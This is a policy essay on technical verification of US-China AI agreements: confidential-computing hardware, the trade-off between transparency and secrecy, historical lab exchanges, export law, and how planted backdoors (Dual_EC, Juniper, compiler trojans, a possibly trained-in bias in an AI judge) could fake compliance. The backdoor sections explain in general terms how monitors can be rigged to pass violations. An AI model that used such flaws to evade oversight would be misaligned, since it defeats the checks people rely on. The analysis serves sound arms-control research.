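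Verification research could make more of a difference to this hardware than to repeatable computation. Ammann and Dalrymple think industry won't build the hardware soon enough on its own, and propose a three-year public program costing about $30 million. But industry is doing part of the work anyway. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt the data entering and leaving a single chip for confidential computing. They think future chips may also encrypt the links between chips, which would protect models as well as help with verification.

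The United States, as the leader, seems likely to gain first, since its companies could sell more chips and AI services. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that good monitoring might reduce the need for broad export controls, though governments might want extremely high confidence before relaxing them. If Washington did relax its controls on China, the extra chips would probably help Chinese developers more than any technique discussed here. But that would be a separate decision, which Washington could make either way regardless of who had designed the verification hardware.

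Publishing the research helps the follower more than the leader, because proof of honesty is worth more to a seller that buyers trust less. Ammann and Dalrymple want the program to work in the open so that outsiders can check the design and come to trust it. With a published design, a Chinese cloud company could offer customers in Europe or Southeast Asia evidence that it wasn't reading their data, provided those customers also trusted the factory that made the chips. American companies would gain less from such evidence in countries that already trust them. A joint but secret project would give both rivals an advantage over everyone else, but the hardware would lose the outside scrutiny that makes it credible.

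### Measuring the side effects

For repeatable computation, ByteDance's comparison should test the exact method against the best available correction, not against software that lets training collapse. It should also measure the total computing time needed to reach a given score, including any slowdown from exactness. If each step takes 25% longer, as in Jiang's test, the exact method saves time only if it reaches that score in fewer than 80% as many steps (1 ÷ 1.25). If each step takes 4% longer, the threshold is about 96%. Running the test with both large and small amounts of computing power would show whether a developer with fewer chips gains proportionally more.

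The danger of joint work depends on how much each side gains from the other. Even a large saving wouldn't show that the work was dangerous, because developers would have every reason to adopt the method anyway. To measure each side's gain, American and Chinese engineers could each build their best version of the tool for the same public model before a joint project began, and a neutral laboratory could record how fast each version ran. Comparing the joint version with both earlier ones would then show who had learned more. Each team might hold back its best techniques at the start, which would exaggerate its own apparent gain, so the laboratory should also track how fast each country's published systems improve.

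Secure hardware requires a different measurement, since it mainly affects customers. Researchers could compare how quickly hospitals, banks and defense ministries adopt AI from similar providers with and without hardware-backed proof, analyzing American and Chinese providers separately. If offering proof brought Chinese providers many more customers than it brought American ones, Washington would have a reason to object to publishing the hardware design, even if it had no objection to a joint network tap.

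## What secrets the work could expose

A verification tool could show a rival how a country's chips and data centers work, even if it does nothing to improve the rival's AI. While designing the tool, engineers may disclose the inner workings of a chip, weaknesses they know about, or how their country tests equipment against attack. Once the tool is running, it may expose model weights, training methods, customers' data or the layout of the site.

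A design team can leak only what its members know or can find out, and its contact with the rival ends when the project does. A monitoring device stays next to the secrets for as long as the treaty lasts, so even a slow leak adds up. A state can avoid most leaks from design work by refusing to design with its rival, but it can avoid leaks from monitoring only by refusing to be monitored.

### Enough to catch cheating, too little to exploit

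Arms control agreements are rare, even though they would save both sides money spent on arms races. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states fear giving inspectors the access needed to verify an agreement, because that access would also reveal where they are weak. The usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view because a state could always prove its honesty by giving inspectors enough access.

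An agreement that relies on such access has to meet two conditions at once:

- Transparency: the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough that cheating doesn't pay.
- Security: the monitoring must not reveal so much that the verifier would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep to the agreement.

The transparency condition sets a minimum for t, the chance that monitoring detects a violation. The security condition sets a maximum, because closer monitoring usually reveals more secrets. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

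Suppose the prover would gain 10 units from a violation and lose 40 if exposed. By the deterrence inequality given earlier, t must be above 10/40, or 25%. Suppose also that each percentage point of detection gives the verifier military secrets worth one unit, and that the verifier will break the agreement if those secrets are worth more than 20 units. Then t can't exceed 20%, so no level of monitoring both deters cheating and keeps the verifier in the agreement. A tool that gave away half as much per percentage point would raise the maximum to 40%, and any level between 25% and 40% would work.

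In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed nothing except violations, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. This result is the best theoretical argument for spending money on verification engineering.

Iraq between the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion is their main example of when no level of monitoring could have satisfied both sides. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at certain sites. The security office that had concealed the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors had to examine the office and the palaces to be sure that the programs had ended, but the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American leaders took the obstruction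 as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that turns inspectors away from a data center might likewise be protecting secrets unrelated to any violation.

Negotiators can sometimes loosen the constraint. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors could visit any missile site in either country at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower inspections. At the one production plant open to intrusive monitoring, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

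AI looks like a difficult case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect the conflict between the conditions to be worst when a banned activity resembles civilian work and takes place near other secrets. A forbidden training run would use the same chips as permitted work, in the same building as the owner's best models. In the 1920s, the great powers could limit battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build in open shipyards. They never managed to limit air forces, partly because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. Large data centers are as easy to spot as battleships under construction, but, as with aircraft factories, it is hard to judge what they are for.

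Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from three historical settings they chose. The arms races in those settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but we can't tell from this how much of it better monitoring would have prevented. They also discuss letting a third party do the monitoring and report only whether a state complies, which is similar to the idea behind a neutral data center. The weakness, as Iraq discovered, is that a rival may infiltrate the third party.

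### What each mechanism gives away

An inspector who walks through a data center to count chips also sees the cabling, the cooling plant, the power supply and the guards' routines. The cabling may suggest how the owner divides up large training runs, and the rest would help someone planning sabotage or a missile strike. The host can keep inspectors to an agreed route and cover equipment that they don't need to count. But any covered rack could hide chips, so inspectors would want the host to uncover a few that they pick at random.

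The Open Skies Treaty is an example of limiting an instrument instead of a person. Besides the cap on sensor resolution, Bucknall and colleagues describe two safeguards for the observed country. It can inspect the visitors' aircraft before the flight to confirm that the plane is unarmed and carries only the agreed sensors, or it can supply its own aircraft for the visitors to use.

Under an AI treaty, the host could supply a power meter, the verifier could test it, and the two could agree on how often it takes readings. Hourly averages show how busy a cluster is. Thousands of readings per second might also show the timing of its training steps, which could help a competitor work out how the owner trains its models. The same timing helps a verifier tell training from inference, so less frequent readings would protect the owner, but the verifier would catch fewer violations.

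The Open Skies treaty's cap on image resolution didn't end suspicion, because it couldn't control what governments did with the images. When the United States announced in 2020 that it was leaving the treaty, it accused Russia of using the images to help target critical infrastructure.

Joint chip design exposes most secrets before the chip exists. The engineers may need to discuss where a processor stores its keys, how the factory tests it, and which flaws remain unfixed. Even an engineer who rejects an enclosure because a particular laser could cut through it undetected reveals something about their own side's methods of attack. This complicates Aarne and Petrie's method of joint design, because the explanations that make a backdoor harder to hide also reveal more of what each side knows.

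The partners can reduce these leaks by starting from a public design, such as OpenTitan, and keeping the device outside the AI chip. Each side could also test the device in its own laboratory and report only whether it accepts it. That would protect its testing methods, but if it rejected the device without giving reasons, the designers would not know what to fix.

Hash commitments reveal far less, but a verifier can still test guesses about a short or predictable file by hashing each guess and checking for a match. If the file contains only a six-digit number, an ordinary computer can try all million possibilities in about a second. A verifier could also hash the weights of well-known public models to find out whether the prover was using one of them.

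The prover can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it and keeping that number secret until an audit. If the number is 128 bits long, the verifier would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 values for every guess about the file. The quantity and timing of the hashes would still show how busy the cluster was, unless the equipment sent them at a constant rate and filled the gaps with dummy hashes.

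Replay poses the greater danger, so Cankaya would confine it to the sealed audit room. If each audit releases only a pass or a fail, 1,000 audits can reveal at most 1,000 bits. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up eight trillion bits when stored at eight bits each, so nobody could smuggle them out this way. But 1,000 bits would be enough for three 256-bit encryption keys, so the machines that produce the verdicts should never have access to such keys.

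A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's private data, but the verifier still has to know which statement it proves. A proof that a model with 80 layers of a certain size produced a given answer reveals the number and size of the layers. The time needed to produce the proof may also reveal roughly how large the computation was. The prover can pad every model to one of a few standard sizes so that the proofs look alike, but this adds computation to a method that already requires a lot of it. The statement can also be less specific. If a treaty caps training at 10^25 FLOP, the proof should show that a run stayed below the cap without giving the total.

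Hash commitments and zero-knowledge proofs are the easiest of these mechanisms to develop with a rival. The mathematics is public, and engineers can test their code on public models, so neither side has to share any secrets. Inspections and chips can't be developed this way, because the secrets are in the buildings and the hardware.

### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) suggests that a device's complexity affects how safely rivals can share it. It draws on the case of Permissive Action Links, the warhead locks that the United States described to the Soviet Union in the 1960s. A competent engineer who learns the basic idea of a simple lock can build one without much help. A sophisticated lock depends on practical know-how that is hard to write down, so its makers would have to work closely with the recipients and might reveal how the warhead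 works while explaining how the lock fits into it.

China didn't receive the same help. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts a tour of China's nuclear test site by Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Chinese specialists told Agnew they wanted the locks. He favored sharing them but couldn't persuade the US government. By 1994, Hecker and colleagues at Los Alamos thought China might have obtained help from Russia instead. If so, the refusal kept American know-how secret, but Washington lost a chance to learn how well China protected its weapons.

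By Ding's account, a fiber splitter should be easy to share and a guarantee processor should be hard to share. The precedent is a weaker guide to how much the recipient has to trust the device. Moscow could build its own lock from the American idea, so it never had to install an American one. A monitored state, however, has to let the verifier's equipment, or a device that both sides accept, into its data centers.

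### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

The exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories are a closer precedent, because verification was one of their subjects. Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978. In July 1994, the State Department authorized a formal program between the three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, chiefly the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. Hecker, who then ran Los Alamos, had lobbied for the program.

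The program was modest and closely supervised. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes its main project, a demonstration near Beijing of ways to guard and account for nuclear material. The Chinese side supplied a vault-like room, the material and the instruments to measure it, while the American side provided security sensors, a display for monitoring entries and alarms, and accounting software. Another project compared methods of tracing airborne material back to its source, which can help detect a nuclear test. No money went to China, and officials from six parts of the US government oversaw the work. Hecker complains that this supervision narrowed the program so much that Los Alamos lost its close ties with China's weapons scientists.

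Chinese institutes guarded their secrets too. In 1996, American scientists proposed that the two countries jointly analyze the seismic signals from mining, so that monitors wouldn't mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. According to Prindle, the institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out how powerful its past tests had been. A seismic record from a blast of known size shows how strongly the local rock transmits shocks, and an analyst can use that to estimate the power of earlier tests from old recordings.

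The exchanges ended after a House select committee led by Representative Christopher Cox investigated Chinese acquisition of American technology. The committee's *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), a chapter of what became known as the Cox Report, contains the warhead allegations. The table compares its allegations with other evidence.

| Charge in the Cox Report | Other evidence |
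|---|---|
| China stole classified information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced | US intelligence agencies confirmed that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage |
| The thefts saved China years of work, and its next warheads would use elements of American designs | An expert panel judged that the information had probably sped up parts of China's program, but more likely informed Chinese designs than served as a blueprint |
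| Laboratory exchanges helped China target American weapons scientists | No public evidence shows that a warhead secret passed through the exchanges |

The espionage was real, and the Congressional Research Service (2000) quotes the intelligence agencies' finding that the stolen information "probably accelerated" China's development of future weapons. How the information got out is much less certain. In 1995, a Chinese informant gave the CIA a Chinese document containing details of the W-88. The joint projects began in 1997, so they can't have been the source of those details. The details could have leaked during earlier visits or by many other routes.

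Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker regards Lee's security violations as egregious, but says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

Di Capua (1999), of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, replied to the committee in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* that officials had recognized the danger from the start and taken decisive steps to manage it, which the committee didn't discuss. The reply appeared in a collection by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, who called a number of the Cox Report's conclusions unwarranted. Hecker and Di Capua were defending their own laboratories' work, so their assurances deserve some caution. But the committee acknowledged that the US government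 had never properly weighed the risks of such exchanges against the benefits. In recommendations published by the Arms Control Association, the committee asked for a study of the risks by July 1999.

The expert panel, led by Admiral David Jeremiah, asked for a similar assessment and pointed out that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable for nuclear safety and nonproliferation, but the exchanges stopped anyway. When Hecker and others tried to revive them a few years later, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The general had personal reasons for his request, because the report had led many people in China to believe that their weapons scientists owed their success to theft.

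A joint verification project could end the same way even if it never leaked anything. It might end because secrets were stolen elsewhere and the partners couldn't disprove an accusation that the project had leaked them. They would therefore need detailed records of what they had shared.

### Published designs and export law

American export controls can make an ordinary technical conversation illegal, and developing the technology openly is one way to avoid this. Under the Export Administration Regulations, as they stood in 2025, unclassified technology and software counted as published if anyone could obtain and share them freely. Posting them on a public website was enough. Published material generally fell outside the regulations, so an American engineer could discuss a public design with a Chinese colleague without a license. Research that the team intended to publish also generally fell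 outside them, provided the team had accepted no secrecy restrictions.

This exemption covered the results of research, but not the controlled information that went into it. If a chipmaker gave the joint team unpublished details of an advanced processor, it might need a license even if the team planned to publish all its findings. Showing those details to a Chinese citizen in California counted as an export to China. Shipping a network tap to China could also require a license, even after its plans were published. Under separate rules for encryption software, developers who published code with nonstandard cryptography had to notify the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. This requirement could affect new kinds of zero-knowledge proof.

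Open development therefore removes much of the legal obstacle to joint work on designs and code, as long as the team starts from public material. It helps less with hardware and not at all with classified information. The Commerce Department can revise its rules at short notice, and its order on Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that it is willing to use them in new ways. A project would be wise to get the department's written opinion before its first meeting.

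Legal work can still be politically dangerous. In a December 2025 investigation, the House Select Committee on China criticized research partnerships between the US Energy Department's laboratories and Chinese institutions, including the China Academy of Engineering Physics. One of its "alarming examples" was a published paper on electronic conductivity with co-authors from a Chinese military company. The Cox Report had described how China's intelligence services assembled small pieces of information, some from unclassified publications. By that reasoning, many individually harmless papers on data center monitoring could together show an attacker where to look.

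### Measuring the leaks

Engineers could test both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions on a single cluster. One team would hide violations among ordinary jobs, and another would use the verification tool to look for them. A third team, playing a hostile intelligence service, would receive everything the tool released and try to reconstruct the model's architecture, its training method and the customers' data. Repeating the test with coarser and finer sensors would show how much secrecy is lost for each gain in detection. Each country could run the test on its own machines and keep the results to itself.

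If every setting that caught enough violations also let the hostile team recover something valuable, the mechanism would not be ready for a treaty. A pass would be less conclusive than a failure, because a verifier can store the tool's output and analyze it years later with better methods. The test should therefore give the hostile team the strongest AI models available, and both countries should repeat it as the models improve. Even then, each government would have to judge for itself how much a given secret was worth to its rival.

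A small pilot project could help test whether design work leaks secrets. American and Chinese engineers would build a simple device, such as a network tap, from publicly available parts and test it on public models. They would agree on permitted topics in advance and log every document and question. Counterintelligence officers in each country would then search the log for anything their side would rather have withheld, and for questions that went beyond what the device required. If both countries were satisfied, they could move on to designing an enclosure, which would require the engineers to disclose more about how they would attack it.

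## How a hidden backdoor could fake compliance

A jointly built tool can be worthless if one side has rigged it, even if it leaks no secrets. Each team could plant a weakness in the tool during the months of shared engineering, which might also leak a chip's weak points.

### What counts as a verification backdoor

A verification backdoor is a planted flaw that lets people who know how to use it get violations past a mechanism that should catch them, while the mechanism appears to everyone else to work.

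People also use the word "backdoor" for other faults, which do different damage and need different remedies.

| Problem | Example | Does the tool still catch violations? | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification backdoor | A replay machine passes certain forbidden jobs | Not those of a party who knows the flaw | The verifier |
| Honest bug | A software error makes the tool skip some checks | Usually, and nobody controls which ones it misses | Either side |
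| Backdoor for spying | A network tap secretly sends out model weights | Yes | The prover |
| Hidden off-switch | A rival can shut down the chips from abroad | Yes | The prover |
| Cheating elsewhere | A state trains a model in an undeclared data center | Yes, at the sites it monitors | The verifier |

The Chinese regulator's complaint about Nvidia's H20 chip concerned spying and remote control. A prover can limit both by controlling what enters and leaves a device, as in Cankaya's low-trust design, but this doesn't assure the verifier that a "pass" is true.

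An accidental bug can be as useful to a cheater as a backdoor. If Chinese engineers noticed that an American-built checker always skipped the last job in a batch, and told nobody, they could cheat just as if they had planted the flaw. Inspectors therefore have to look for accidental bugs as well as backdoors. Intent matters most after someone finds the flaw, when the two governments have to decide whether to repair the tool or accuse each other.

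### Why more checks don't help

The sampling formula given earlier assumed that the checker flags every violation it examines. Let d be the probability that it does, and let f again be the share of the work that breaks the rules. A random check exposes the prover only if it lands on a violation (probability f) and then flags it (probability d), so it succeeds with probability f·d. The probability that n independent checks all miss is

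(1 − f·d)^n.

The table shows this probability when 1% of the work breaks the rules.

| Chance that the checker flags a violation (d) | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 50% | 22% | About 1 in 3.4 million |
| 10% | 74% | 5.0% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

A weak checker mainly costs money, because a verifier whose tool flags only a tenth of violations can compensate by running ten times as many checks. But if the tool flags no violations (d = 0), the chance that all n checks miss, (1 − d)^n, stays at 1 however many checks the verifier runs.

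Ordinary errors rarely push d to 0. If a tool misses one violation in ten at random, the prover can't tell which ones it will miss, so repeated cheating is risky for the prover. A backdoor lets the prover make the tool miss the violations it commits. If the verifier tests the tool on 1,000 sample violations and the tool flags them all, the verifier will conclude that d is close to 100%. But d may still be 0 for the prover's actual violations, because the prover knows how to trigger the flaw and the testers don't.

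A verifier can't be sure whether a backdoor exists, so it has to allow for the possibility. If b is the probability that the prover has one that always works, the overall chance of missing the violations is

b + (1 − b)(1 − f·d)^n,

which never falls below b. With b at 5%, f at 1% and an otherwise perfect tool, 300 checks leave a 9.7% chance of missing everything. Raising the number to 3,000 brings this down to 5.0%, and a million checks would leave it there. Beyond a certain point, the verifier should spend its money on lowering b, by inspecting the tool or cross-checking it against a second device.

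### Where a flaw could sit

Mechanisms with more layers have more places to hide a backdoor. A glass splitter is only a piece of glass, whereas a replay cluster combines a written specification, published constants, software, the compilers that translated it, and advanced chips.

The specification sets out what the tool should do. Reviewers have to check that it contains no rule that would let violations through even if the engineers followed it perfectly, such as an exemption for maintenance traffic that is broader than maintenance requires. Anyone can read a published specification, so this is the easiest layer to examine. But reviewers have to think of the violation that a rule allows, and a mathematical proof won't help them, because it shows only that the code matches the specification.

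Many designs also contain constants, which are fixed numbers that everyone using the design must share. The checker must rule out that somebody chose a constant because it has a property only they know about. Studying the number may not reveal that property, so the checker needs to know how the designers picked it. Both cases below are examples of this problem.

In software, the danger is code that behaves differently under some rare condition. Reviewers can read every line of a short program and sometimes prove that it is correct. Large programs are much harder to check, partly because they include code from outside projects, as the compression tool XZ Utils illustrates.

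Reading a program's source code isn't always enough to find a backdoor. A compiler turns source code into the instructions that a chip carries out, and Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, argued in a 1984 lecture that a doctored compiler could add a flaw to a program whose source code was clean. It could also tamper with new versions of itself in the same way, so that even the compiler's source code would look clean. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from software they didn't write entirely themselves. David A. Wheeler, an American software researcher, later developed a partial solution, in which people rebuild the suspect compiler with a second, unrelated one and compare the results. Rivals could each do this in their own laboratories for the small programs inside a monitoring device, provided they could find two compilers that hadn't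 both been altered by the same saboteur.

The checker must also rule out a trojan, a malicious change to the chip's circuit. Such a change may leave little visible trace, as the dopant tampering described earlier shows. In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested visual inspection under conditions that favored the inspector. They had the original design files for four chips, compared them with electron microscope images of the circuits, and found 37 of the 40 places where the two differed. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip, which had the smallest features of the four but is several generations older than current AI chips.

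Aarne and Petrie point out that a state trying to evade limits on AI development would have to compromise a large number of the chips that do the work. That offers some protection, but not in an audit room with three racks, where a few rigged machines might be enough. The audit machines therefore deserve the closest inspection.

If an AI model judges whether a job breaks the rules, the checker also has to make sure the model wasn't trained to let certain jobs pass. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large model.

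### Dual_EC_DRBG

The best-documented suspicion of a planted constant concerns Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), a method of stretching a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of random-looking numbers, which computers use for purposes such as making encryption keys. It relies on two published constants, P and Q. Whoever chooses them can do so in a way that gives them a secret number linking the two. Someone who has that number can predict all later output after seeing a short stretch of it, and as far as the public knows, nobody else can.

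A flaw of this kind could break verification directly, by letting a prover predict which jobs the verifier will pick for its random checks.

Dual_EC became public in the summer of 2004, in a draft from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and at a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace what followed, partly from emails that came out a decade later. They found no document from the time that named the National Security Agency (NSA) as the source of the method, though the NSA had supplied it. The method was thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

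In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the standard, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the method at the workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public half of a random pair of keys. He added that the designers could have derived it openly, but "NSA kyboshed this idea", and he wasn't allowed to discuss it in public. Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

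Two cryptographers at the company Certicom had discovered the possible backdoor earlier, by January 2005, though they apparently didn't tell the ANSI committee. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to ANSI that year. According to Kelsey, the NSA responded that it had generated the constants in a secure, classified way and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. As a compromise, NIST explained in the standard it published in June 2006 how users could generate their own constants, but it advised them not to and denied certification to products that did.

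International review also failed to keep Dual_EC out. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had drafted a standard without it, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and submitted a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included it.

Two academic papers in the spring of 2006 reported a different fault, a measurable bias in the output. Releasing far fewer digits at a time would have stopped the attacks in those papers and also closed the backdoor, but NIST left the method unchanged.

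In August 2007, Ferguson and a Microsoft colleague, Dan Shumow, described the possible backdoor at a cryptography conference. The security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers never to use Dual_EC. NIST answered that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the method in its standard. By the end of the year, academic cryptographers considered Dual_EC dead, but dozens of commercial software libraries offered it, and RSA Security had made it the default in its BSAFE toolkit. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

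In September 2013, The New York Times reported that classified NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within a week, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC and invited new comments on the standard. It acknowledged that new constants might fix the problem, but decided to remove the method because the public had lost confidence in it. According to the research site *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST published the final version of the standard without Dual_EC on June 24, 2015, almost eight years after the public warning.

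Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency has the secret number, so the case against it rests on the leaked memos and its conduct. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, offered an innocent explanation in 2014, saying that the agency wanted Dual_EC for its own use and expected everyone else to avoid it because it was so slow. Bernstein and colleagues note that the NSA has never publicly explained the reported payment to RSA or its instruction to Johnson. The memos and the emails make a strong case, but the emails became public only after the leak.

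*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) gives NIST's own diagnosis, which is that the agency had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, the editing committee had played down outside criticism, and poor records made it hard to reconstruct what had happened. NIST had a way to choose the constants that would have proved there was no backdoor, but apparently nobody used it. Kelsey thought new procedures would mostly not be enough without more independent expertise. A joint verification project would run the same risk if one country's engineers understood the chips much better than the other's.

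### The changed lock at Juniper

Someone else can also take over a backdoor. The American company Juniper used Dual_EC, with its own version of Q, in equipment that protects private networks. In 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. Until Juniper found the change in December 2015, anyone who knew the secret number behind the new Q could have decrypted customers' traffic.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the incident from dozens of old versions of the software. The output looked the same before and after the change, so no test of the output could have revealed it. Juniper had added a second random number generator as a safeguard, but it never ran because of a programming defect. The laboratory that certified the product missed the defect, as did several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in that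 part of the code. Certification and expert review are worth having, but this case suggests that a treaty shouldn't treat either as proof that a device has no backdoor.

### The unexplained seeds

The other case raised similar suspicions but ended differently. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to make digital signatures, which show that a message came from the holder of a particular key. Signatures made with these curves secure much of the web, and an AI treaty would need something like them so that nobody could forge a chip's report or an audit result.

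Each curve has a coefficient, b, that the designers derived by hashing a number called a seed. They couldn't pick the b they wanted, because nobody can control the output of a good hash. But they could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only they knew about. The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts.

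Suspicion grew after the Snowden leaks. In 2014, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who had designed a competing curve, asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA where the seeds came from. Solinas recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the exact words. When the researcher Steve Weis asked NIST for its records on the seeds, the agency answered in 2019 that it had no relevant documents, according to MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. Solinas died in early 2023, and that October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding the seeds' origin.

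Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026. An internal research version of its Claude model had worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from a joke. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program to confirm the result. Starting the generator from the time 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, for example, produces the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

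The result shows how little freedom the NSA had in choosing a seed. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described planting a weak curve by searching about 2^70 seeds. Valsorda calculates that someone free to choose any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, would have had only about 2^30 choices, or a billion. If finding a weak curve takes about 2^70 attempts, a search of 2^30 has roughly a one in a trillion chance of success.

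The generator produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda doesn't know why the designers skipped the others. Valsorda's allowance for 16 candidates more than covers the skipped seeds, so they hardly weaken the conclusion. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that the origin of one seed for a separate family of curves is still unknown.

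### What an unexplained choice costs

For years, outsiders had much the same reason to distrust both sets of numbers, since the NSA had supplied them and wouldn't or couldn't say how it had generated them. The Dual_EC numbers probably hid a backdoor, and the seeds didn't. Technical study alone didn't settle either case; that took a leak for Dual_EC and a reconstruction of the lost method for the seeds.

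The innocent choice still did harm, though nobody has measured how much. Anthropic says most researchers already trusted the curves. But Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, writes that suspicion held back their adoption, and Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography. Valsorda now recommends the curves over Bernstein's, just as signatures that can withstand quantum computers are close to replacing both. Recording the clock readings in 1997 would have prevented most of the dispute.

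Two governments that expect the worst of each other would be less forgiving than cryptographers. They can avoid the problem for constants by choosing them jointly, with the same commit-and-reveal method that supplies the active warden's random numbers. As long as they run it only once, neither side can search for a convenient result. Most design decisions don't involve picking a random number, so the engineers would have to record their reasons for those decisions as they make them.

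### Who would gain

The prover gains most directly from a verification backdoor, because it can break the rules and still pass. But in a treaty between equals, both countries' data centers would contain the same joint device, so a simple flaw would let the rival cheat too once its engineers found it. A saboteur would therefore prefer a flaw that only its own side could use. American intelligence calls this NOBUS, for "nobody but us". A constant with a secret number behind it would be such a flaw, although Checkoway and colleagues show with the Juniper case that others may eventually be able to exploit it too.

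A state acting as verifier would gain little from a flaw that hides its rival's cheating, and more from a backdoor for spying or an off-switch. It might also rig the tool to fail an honest prover, which would give it an excuse to leave the agreement or demand wider inspections. To protect itself against this, the prover needs the right to have any failed check repeated on equipment it trusts.

Governments can pay or pressure even a vendor that has no interest in the treaty, as the reported deal with RSA illustrates. A company that sells AI chips to the prover and verification equipment to both sides would also have a commercial reason to keep the prover happy. Negotiators should therefore ask who the vendor depends on, as well as which country it comes from.

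### What discovery would cost an agreement

Suppose that five years into an agreement, American engineers find that a jointly built replay cluster passes certain forbidden jobs. They can no longer rely on its past verdicts about such jobs. They may not know whether the flaw was deliberate, who planted it if it was, or whether anyone used it. Chinese officials might suspect the Americans of planting the flaw and then announcing its discovery. Even if both governments wanted to continue, they would have to decide what to do while engineers built a replacement.

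NIST had an easier task with Dual_EC because its standard already offered users three other generators. An AI agreement would need a similar backup, ideally a second mechanism that shares no design or supplier with the first. Otherwise, the governments might have to choose between shutting down the affected data centers and trusting each other without any checks.

The damage also depends on where the flaw is. If it is in the replay cluster, hash commitments still bind the prover to its old records, and a clean cluster can recheck those records. A flaw in the tap that makes the hashes is worse, because the records may be false. The treaty should require each state to keep its records for years and treat their destruction as a violation. A state that cheated through a rigged replay cluster would then risk having its earlier violations exposed along with the backdoor.

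## What nuclear arms control learned about shared equipment

Weapons scientists have spent almost forty years on a similar problem. They want an instrument that can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. Two hostile states must both trust the instrument, even though either might have rigged it. Laboratories in the United States, Russia, Britain, Norway and China have worked on prototypes, but no treaty has yet used one to confirm that a warhead is real.

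### Measuring a warhead without revealing it

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count. A future treaty might also limit warheads in storage. Inspectors would then have to confirm that an object in a sealed container was a real warhead before its owner got credit for dismantling it. Otherwise, the owner could dismantle fakes and keep the weapons.

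The plutonium or enriched uranium in a warhead gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector outside the warhead's container can often pick up. The readings help show that the warhead is genuine, but they also reveal the amount and arrangement of the material. The host, who owns the warhead, fears that the instrument will leak the design, while the inspector fears that the instrument has a hidden switch that lets a fake warhead pass. In an AI agreement, the prover would be in the host's position and the verifier in the inspector's.

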